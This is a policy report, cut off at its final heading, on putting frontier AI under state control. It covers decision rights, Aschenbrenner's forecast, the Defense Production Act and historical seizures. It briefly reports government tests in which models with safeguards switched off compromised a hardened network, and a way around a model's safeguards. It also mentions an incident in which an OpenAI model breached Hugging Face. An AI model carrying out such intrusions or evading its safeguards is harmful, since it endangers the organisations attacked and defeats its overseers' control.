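# Nationalising frontier AI, or a joint venture between cloud providers, AI labs and the state

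## What would it mean to put frontier AI under national security control?

National security control of frontier AI means that a government, usually through its defence or intelligence agencies, makes some or all of the main decisions about the most capable AI models. The government could take over the companies that build them, leave the companies alone but reserve a power to forbid certain things, or buy what it needs under defence contracts. Other proposals would create a joint venture between AI companies, data-centre owners and the state, or combine the AI companies into a single national effort that they join more or less willingly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularised the idea in an essay, and a series of disputes between Washington and the AI company Anthropic made it an active policy question in 2026.

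The American companies are still privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the United States is some distance from formal nationalisation, and predicts that the companies will stay private but operate increasingly like regulated strategic infrastructure.

### Labs, weights and data centres

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Some of them are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. They expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people.

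An AI lab produces a file of billions of numbers, called model weights. Training means running enormous amounts of data through a program and adjusting these numbers a little at a time until the program's output is good. This is slow and very expensive, but copying the finished weights is quick and cheap. A thief who copied them and had suitable hardware could run the model without the lab's monitoring or permission.

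Most of the expense is computing capacity, or "compute". The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. According to OpenAI's disclosures, its capacity is 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes.

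OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own the data centres. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, so newcomers can hardly catch up.

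Anthropic shows how dependent a lab can become on its compute suppliers. By the end of September 2026 it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which is based on the company's prospectus. Its revenue for the quarter ending that month was $16.96 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at that rate. Some of its suppliers are also its rivals. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that cloud providers with their own models might favour those models when they price and allocate computing capacity. Google, for example, divides its chips between DeepMind, its other businesses and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI.

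A government that took over OpenAI today would get the model weights, the staff who stayed and the company's leases, but few data centres.

### Why security agencies take an interest

Cyber operations are the clearest case. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded. That network was small and weakly defended, so the institute then built harder ones. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which it published on 1 December, covers tests on a network called Zero Energy that had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack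 AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The test conditions favoured the models in some ways. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network in real time, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) also reports his remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Even if these conditions helped the models a lot, they still progressed from a weak network to a hardened one in about eight months.

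A security agency that reads such results will probably want to use the capability itself and keep it away from everyone else. The US National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos by June to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review. An agency can get to use the model with a contract and a login, but keeping the capability from others requires some say over who holds the weights and who gets access to the model.

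### Five decision rights

Nationalisation ordinarily means that the state takes ownership of private assets, and *Soft Nationalization* starts from this traditional definition. But ownership is a poor guide to who makes the decisions, so it helps to break control into five decision rights, which different parties can hold in different combinations.

The right to *start training* is the power to decide whether a new frontier model gets built, when, and with how much compute. In the United States, the labs hold this right. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to block training runs as well as releases, and that labs should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (Axios, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026). For a project under direct government control, Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety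 Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would give the right to a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress to approve or refuse each new model.

The state could also gain the same right indirectly, by controlling access to chips. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, lets the president prioritise contracts and allocate goods for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that a president might use it to reserve so much compute for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, without any change of ownership. Whether Congress and the courts would allow this is contested.

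To *hold the weights* is to have custody of the file and the machines that store it. A lab that rents its hardware already shares some of this custody with its cloud provider. The case for state involvement is stronger here than for the other rights, because the likely thieves include foreign intelligence services, and a RAND study cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that private companies may be unable to keep them out without government help. But a government can help secure the weights without taking custody of them, which would be a much larger step.

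The right to *approve release* covers who outside the lab may use a model, and when. It is the least settled of the five rights. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, although it had no specific authority to block a deployment, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out. In June the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, reportedly after Amazon's cloud division told officials about a way around its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that Washington now had the power and the will to stop a model, but no clear answer about who should decide to do so or on what evidence.

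A government can have the right to test frontier models without the right to block their release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examined a proposed framework that would require every frontier model to go through an evaluation at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, before release. The office could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

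To *set permitted uses* is to decide what customers, including the military, may do with a model. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) was almost entirely about this right. Anthropic was willing to supply the military but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department held, roughly, that a vendor should not be able to veto lawful uses.

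The last right, to *take the profits*, is what most people mean by owning a company, but it can be separated from the other rights quite easily. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a class of shares for the founders' company with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. A trust holds another class, which also has no claim on profits but lets the trust elect a majority of the board. Strategic business partners hold mostly shares of a third class, which have a normal economic stake but no votes.

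Governments can also separate ownership from control. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that any such stake should sit in a separate public fund with its votes capped or suspended. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to have control as well. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes his plan, says the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, and the government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful. Both proposals count as public ownership, but Kalash's fund would collect dividends without making decisions. A government can also exercise control without ownership, as the White House did when it held up Fable 5 while owning no shares in Anthropic.

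### From regulation to full nationalisation

Under *private ownership with regulation*, labs keep all five rights, subject to legal limits, which can be strong. For example, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a government power to stop or discourage the release of a model that poses a serious danger of catastrophe. Some writers call it soft nationalisation when such limits pile up through many separate measures without a change of owner. The table has no row for it because nobody designed it as a whole.

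In *defence contracting*, the state buys work or products from a firm that stays private, as the Pentagon does with aircraft manufacturers. The contract sets out what the state may do with the product, so the state and the firm negotiate who decides the permitted uses.

In a *voluntary merger*, the labs agree to combine their work in one national effort, possibly because the state has made the alternative unattractive. In a *joint venture*, labs, cloud providers and the state fund and govern a separate enterprise together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a related arrangement, a US-led partnership with allied countries that private developers could join. Developers who stayed out would face no formal ban, but the partnership would get the most advanced chips first, and outsiders would mostly build smaller models or adapt the partnership's.

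Most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories are *government-owned, contractor-operated*. The state owns the site and the product, and a private firm or university runs the laboratory under contract. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) cites Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the contractor UT-Battelle operates, as evidence that government has worked with the technology industry in this way for decades.

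*Full nationalisation* means that the state owns the lab and directs its work, which it could do through a government agency or a state-owned company. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into government agencies that would produce AI as a public good, with the research side run much like a national laboratory. Contrary Research's *Intel and the Rise of US Tech Nationalization* describes how the US government used a state-owned company, Conrail, to absorb bankrupt freight railways in the 1970s. Conrail returned to private ownership in 1987.

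The table gives the holder of each right under the usual design of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Start training | Hold the weights | Approve release | Set permitted uses | Take the profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership with regulation | Lab, unless the law lets the state block it | Lab, often on rented machines | Lab, unless the law lets the state block it | Lab, within the law | Lab's shareholders |
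| Defence contracting | Lab; the state for models it commissions | Lab; copies may run on state systems | Lab for the public; the state for its own systems | Lab and state, by contract | Lab's shareholders |
| Voluntary merger | Board of the merged lab | Merged lab | Merged lab, with any veto the state won in the deal | Merged lab, on terms agreed with the state | Shareholders of the merged lab |
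| Joint venture | Joint board | The venture, on the cloud providers' machines | Joint board, probably with a state veto | Joint board; the state for military uses | All partners, by agreed shares |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated | State; the contractor does the work | State, with the contractor as custodian | State | State | State; the contractor earns a fee |
| Full nationalisation | State | State | State | State | State |

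The rows for the merger and the joint venture are the least certain because nobody has yet built either for frontier AI, and most of their entries would depend on the founding agreement. The last two rows are nearly identical, differing mainly in who employs the researchers. This matters because few people can train a frontier model, and they have other offers.

The table also doesn't show how many projects there are. Centralisation, meaning a reduction to one project that trains frontier models, is a separate choice from ownership. A government could nationalise two labs and run them as competitors, or a merger could leave a single lab that is entirely privately owned. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that its proposed allied partnership would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, though it allows that even without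 a government plan, rising costs might leave very few organisations training frontier models.

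## What did Aschenbrenner propose, and has it come true?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about where AI was heading. The retrospective *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that he had been an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and that he says the company dismissed him that spring. He then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile (2024), so he has a financial interest in some of his forecasts.

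In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will end up in charge of building superintelligence. He calls this effort "The Project" and expects it to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would go up at record speed.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction that the US government will take control of frontier AI whether people like it or not. But he also argues that it should, because the alternatives are worse. Either claim could be right without the other. Washington could take over and do it badly, or it could ignore sound arguments for state control.

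Aschenbrenner expected the US government to act late and then very quickly, as it did in March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. For AI, the trigger might be a model that hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the labs.

### Three ways to organise it

The chapter has only about a paragraph on organisation. Aschenbrenner doesn't rule out literal nationalisation, with researchers working for the military, but he expects something more discreet and names three possibilities.

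Aschenbrenner suggests that the labs might become defence contractors like Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing developed long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner, and he expects superintelligence to follow a similar path. The government would keep the military uses for itself, and companies would develop civilian ones once the most dangerous period was over.

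The big cloud providers, the labs and the government might instead set up a *joint venture*, "perhaps via defense contracting or similar". This overlaps with the Boeing model, because a defence contract could legally create the venture. Or the labs might *merge* into one national effort, more or less "voluntarily". Aschenbrenner himself puts that word in quotation marks, and he compares the merger to the commitments that AI labs "voluntarily" made to the White House in 2023.

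Aschenbrenner puts the government "at the helm" but says almost nothing about who would approve a release or take the profits, leaving the details as "a story for another day". In a footnote, he notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time.

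Aschenbrenner notes in the other footnote that companies help make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess an assembled one. By that standard, he says, his main version of the project would be "unprecedentedly privatized". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the same proposal as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that might leave the labs about as private as Boeing.

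### Four arguments for state control

Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft alone justifies the project. If Chinese intelligence made stealing model weights its top priority, he argues, a private company probably couldn't stop it. Good enough security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside facilities built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. The risk of theft is a strong reason to involve the intelligence agencies. It is a weaker reason for the government to decide what to train, since the government already vets staff and protects secrets at defence contractors that remain private.

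The *chain of command* argument concerns who would control superintelligence, which would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government, and wouldn't even need the lab's employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. Governments, by contrast, have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have worked for centuries. But a president whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials would also need far fewer people to agree to an illegal order, so superintelligence would weaken the checks Aschenbrenner relies on to control it.

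His *safety* argument is that several labs might race through an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and none could stop to fix a problem without falling behind. A project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner considers regulation too slow for a situation that changes every week, though he admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

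This is mostly an argument for centralisation, since a private merger would also end the race between American labs. It also assumes that the government would be more willing to slow down than the labs are. But in September 2026, Altman and Amodei backed proposals to pace development so that safety work could keep up, and President Trump rejected the proposals, citing competition with China, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

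The last argument is *rivalry with China* and other authoritarian states. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to pool its work with allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, as Churchill and Roosevelt did for nuclear weapons in the secret Quebec Agreement. The alliance would then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects and accepted safety rules, which the United States would enforce if necessary. This plan clearly needs a government, because a company can't sign treaties or defend data centres against a military attack. However, the more the project is about beating China, the harder it is for the United States to use its lead over China for safety work.

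### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for something similar. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, and all 12 members voted to approve the report.

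The commission suggested two measures. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, which would oblige suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. These measures are close to the Boeing model. The recommendation doesn't mention buying or merging labs, and it leaves open who would hold the weights.

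The commission also says AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what others call superintelligence.

Two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still making the case to Axios (2025) the following February. The US Department of Energy has since called AI a "new Manhattan Project" on social media. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replies that the original project is a warning about what happens when a state conscripts science and secrecy replaces open inquiry.

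### Is a government project inevitable?

The best reply to the forecast is *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, which the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok published a month after the essay (Tabarrok, 2024). He accepts that investment will grow enormously, that this will produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military power, but he denies that a government takeover follows.

He objects that, by the same reasoning, electricity should have had a Manhattan Project. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, and a country without it would lose any war, yet its development was mostly private. The same goes for steel, explosives, computing and the internet. The government is a customer for all of these, and often not the largest. It can accept this because it keeps the last few steps of weapons production secret. Anyone can buy electricity, but building a B-2 bomber also takes the right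 blueprints and engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees nearly their whole supply chain.

The crux is whether AGI is more like electricity or a bomb. Tabarrok uses Aschenbrenner's own evidence to argue for electricity. On SWE-Bench, a test made of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself and 14–23% inside Devin, which adds tools for working as a software agent. If raw models need that much added tooling to be useful, the military can buy the model like anyone else and keep the tools secret.

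Aaron Scher objected in the comments that AI able to work across the whole economy would threaten American dominance even if integrating it took a lot of effort. He would restrict both the model and its integration, and be strictest at the stage that is most expensive or easiest to deny to others. He thought that stage might be the model, because AI chips are concentrated in a few hands.

Events since then have supported each side on a different point. The British security tests of 2026, in which general-purpose OpenAI models broke into a hardened network without human help, are evidence against the comparison with electricity. A commercial model that can do this is already close to a finished weapon, at least in cyber operations, which leaves less of the final work to be done in secret. But Tabarrok has been right about Washington so far, because the government has pressed the labs for access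 and safeguards without taking over their work.

### What industry leaders said in 2026

Altman has been more sympathetic to state control than the other main lab chiefs, though he has never asked for a takeover. In March he said he had long thought building AGI "might be better" as a government project, but that this didn't look very likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. The same week he wrote that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) also reports that he called the government's treatment of Anthropic in their dispute over military uses an extremely scary precedent.

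Altman's actual offer has been a share of the money. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that Altman first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025. By July 2026 he was suggesting that every leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a public fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. In September, with OpenAI's Astra model close to release, he called the government's voluntary review of it a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

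A month later Altman described three possible endgames for AI to his staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In the first, an international agency inspects all the labs, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In the second, which he called the "Demis plan" after Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the main labs merge or work under one body that supplies models to member countries. In the third, which he called terrible, one company gets so far ahead with self-improving AI that it shuts its rivals out of computing power.

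The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that Altman favours the inspection agency, while Inc. Russia says OpenAI has not yet settled its position and intends to do so within a year. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Altman also told POLITICO that it would be unacceptable for one lab alone to have the strongest models and decide who could use them. This objection would seem to apply to a single merged lab too, unless outsiders controlled access.

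Alex Karp has talked about nationalisation more than anyone. He runs Palantir, which sells software and AI to governments and militaries. In March he told a technology summit that companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they eliminated white-collar jobs while refusing to work with the military. Elon Musk replied "Good point". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June Karp had spent six months warning other chief executives, and that he advised them to stop boasting that AI had let them fire people.

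That month Karp also said that Bernie Sanders's plan for 50% public ownership would look timid in two years. The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026) presents this as a prediction of full nationalisation, but the words it quotes are about what people will think by 2028.

In September Karp gave a different reason. He told CNBC that a company whose product might destroy a tenth of the world faces unlimited liability, and that its only way out is to go to the government and say "Nationalise us, please". He said he was unsure whether the government should agree, and he expected the value of any such company to collapse. NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* also quotes his doubts that an AI lab with such liabilities would ever file for a stock market listing, though Anthropic has since filed for one.

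David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, firmly opposes nationalisation. He said in June that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He worries most about a "central government AI" that could watch Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. In his view, beating China would then be pointless, because America would have built China's system at home. He partly blamed the lab chiefs for the popularity of public ownership, because they had predicted mass unemployment. Ma quotes him as almost willing to support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax".

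Outside the industry, Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technology has prompted calls for central control in the name of safety or jobs, and that AI is only the latest. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), by contrast, the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't be left to control. This is essentially Aschenbrenner's chain-of-command argument, though Ackerman is much less friendly to the companies.

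### The forecast in December 2026

Most of the deadlines are still ahead. The table covers the main predictions from the essays.

| Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | Probably met across the industry; Anthropic alone was selling at a rate of about $68 billion a year |
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | June 2026 | Deadline passed; no public confirmation |
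| A frightening demonstration of what AI can do | Before the project starts | Happened |
| Washington becomes alarmed and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Partly happened |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | None given | Has not happened; companies are paying |
| The leading labs merge | None given | Has not happened |
| The core research team moves to a secure site | End of 2028 | Has not happened; two years left |
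| The intelligence explosion is under way | 2028 or 2029 | Deadline not reached |
| Superintelligence exists | 2030 | Deadline not reached |

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction that the leak to China would happen within 12 to 24 months. This is the only prediction here that might have plainly failed, but it is also the hardest to check, because a successful theft could stay secret for years. The FBI arrested an alleged spy at OpenAI in October 2026, but the suspect is a Saudi national, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

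Aschenbrenner was largely right about the alarm. Besides the British tests, there was a real incident in July, when an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The US government reacted, but much more mildly than he expected. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reports that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc". Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on the risks.

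A defender of the forecast could say that such projects begin slowly. In Aschenbrenner's account, the government set up a uranium committee after Einstein's letter in 1939 but achieved little until it launched a full-scale effort in December 1941.

The merger looks further away. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a joint standards body but haven't agreed on the main questions. Anthropic also now has its own public shareholders. Trump told TIME that he "might" have the government take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and pointed to its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Intel stake came without a board seat, so a similar stake in an AI lab would give the state a share of the profits but no say over training or release.

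Whether Aschenbrenner's main forecast is on course depends on what counts as the project. He predicted a research team at a secure site, public spending on the scale of a war, and a government that gives the orders. None of these exists yet, but the forecast runs to the end of 2028. Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but argues that nationalisation begins with equity stakes, procurement and national-security vetoes, and so has already begun. That definition would make Aschenbrenner right early, but it is much broader than his forecast, and almost any government involvement would meet it.

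## Could the government take over an AI lab outright?

The main American precedent for full state control of a new technology is the atomic bomb. The government ran that project successfully, but unlike with AI today, there were no private companies building the technology in 1942 for it to take over.

### The Manhattan Project and the nuclear monopoly

The army ran the Manhattan Project. Major General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers directed it from 1942 to 1946, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project* says it employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, or about $27 billion in 2023 prices. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost at $2.2 billion, which paid for production plants and whole towns in Tennessee, Washington and New Mexico, as well as research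 at universities from Columbia to Berkeley.

In the Manhattan Project, the US government owned the plants but left most of the daily work to contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. The army decided what to build, and the contractors supplied managers and engineers the army didn't have. This was an early version of the government-owned, contractor-operated model.

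Very few members of Congress knew they were paying for an atomic bomb. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that building one would cost $400 million. Alex Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) quotes Bush's letter, in which he wrote that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million through an innocuous clause that only eight legislators understood, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Senator Harry Truman asked about the spending, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop his investigation, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts.

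A memo by Patterson (1945), the under-secretary of war, discusses a congressman named Engel who wanted a breakdown of the costs. Patterson recommended showing Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders pick two senators and two congressmen, all very discreet, to visit the main sites.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the state's wartime monopoly permanent and moved the project from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members needed Senate approval. The commission owned all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon, and information about nuclear weapons was secret as soon as anyone, even a private researcher, produced it. Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 by letting private companies build and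 run reactors under licence.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 promised just compensation to anyone who already owned fissionable material, but hardly anyone did, so the government paid almost nothing for its monopoly. A similar law for AI might give a federal commission ownership of all model weights above a certain capability, but those weights already belong to companies with shareholders, customers and debts.

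Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She does find one parallel useful, which is that both nuclear command and frontier AI labs put enormous responsibility on one person. The US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier lab can similarly decide alone to release a dangerous model.

But launching a nuclear weapon and releasing a model are very different decisions. A launch could kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, when some of its users turn it to cyberattacks or biological weapons. A command system built for a few launch decisions therefore has little to offer for a product that the public helps improve and millions of people use every day. Nationalisation might also still leave the release decision with one person, the president, whose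 sole authority over nuclear weapons already worries most Americans, according to polling that Gibbons cites.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Officials who want leverage over a lab usually turn to the Defense Production Act. After the Pentagon threatened in February to use the act against Anthropic, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) examined how it would apply to AI in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

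The *priority* power lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. For an AI lab, this means the government gets the same model as everyone else, but first. The government uses this power regularly, including for software, and Rozenshtein considers it well established.

The *allocation* power goes much further. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before using it to control the civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting civilian supply, according to the Congressional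 Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents have used the power so little since the 1950s that courts have hardly tested it.

The *investment* power covers loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchases that help companies produce more of what defence needs. The Trump administration used it in October 2026 to increase petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). The sums are small by AI standards. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since fiscal year 2020, and purchases and subsidies totalling more than $50 million for a single shortfall need an act of Congress.

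Whether any of this applies to model training depends on what the government demands. Its position is probably strongest when it reserves chips for its own project, as Hastings-Woodhouse imagined, because chips are physical goods in short supply, much as aluminium was in 1951.

Suppose instead that the government wants an existing model without the lab's restrictions on how customers may use it. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms. The lab would reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it offers no version without them. Federal regulations let a company refuse a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thinks the very broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

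An order to retrain the model is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, argues that if Congress wanted to require companies to supply things they don't normally make, it should say so clearly in the law. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague statutes, and it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason. But the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, which the government could cite to support such an order.

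The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. But the FBI was relying on a much more general law, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. A lab could also object that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech by making it express values it rejects. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether training a model counts as speech.

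None of these powers transfers ownership. The original 1950 act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse decades ago. It also dropped the controls on wages, labour disputes and consumer credit, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

Most of what remains expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of September's stopgap spending law. During the last lapse, in autumn 2025, agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, so a long lapse is unlikely. A House bill that passed committee 41–0 would extend it to 2031 but restrict priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. This limit might have little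 effect, because the president can declare a national emergency alone.

The government can usefully threaten to use a power even when its legal basis is doubtful. Refusing a Defense Production Act order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects that a lab would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Many companies would probably rather negotiate.

### The steel seizure case

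In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, and the secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court held that a president's power to seize property must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it to Truman. The DPA still allowed requisition at the time, but the administration hadn't used that power and told the court that the procedure was too slow for the emergency.

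Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. If a president took over an AI lab by executive order today, that power would be uncertain or at its weakest, and the president would lack even the requisition powers that Truman had but did not use.

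One seizure law from that period, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a priority military order, in return for fair compensation. But it applies only to orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme, so it suits a weapons manufacturer much better than an AI lab with millions of civilian customers.

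Congress could solve most of these problems by passing a new law. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law, and Congress then set the owners' compensation. The railways went back to private management in 1920. So the government could very probably take over a lab lawfully if Congress agreed, but it would have to pay the owners.

### What would Anthropic cost?

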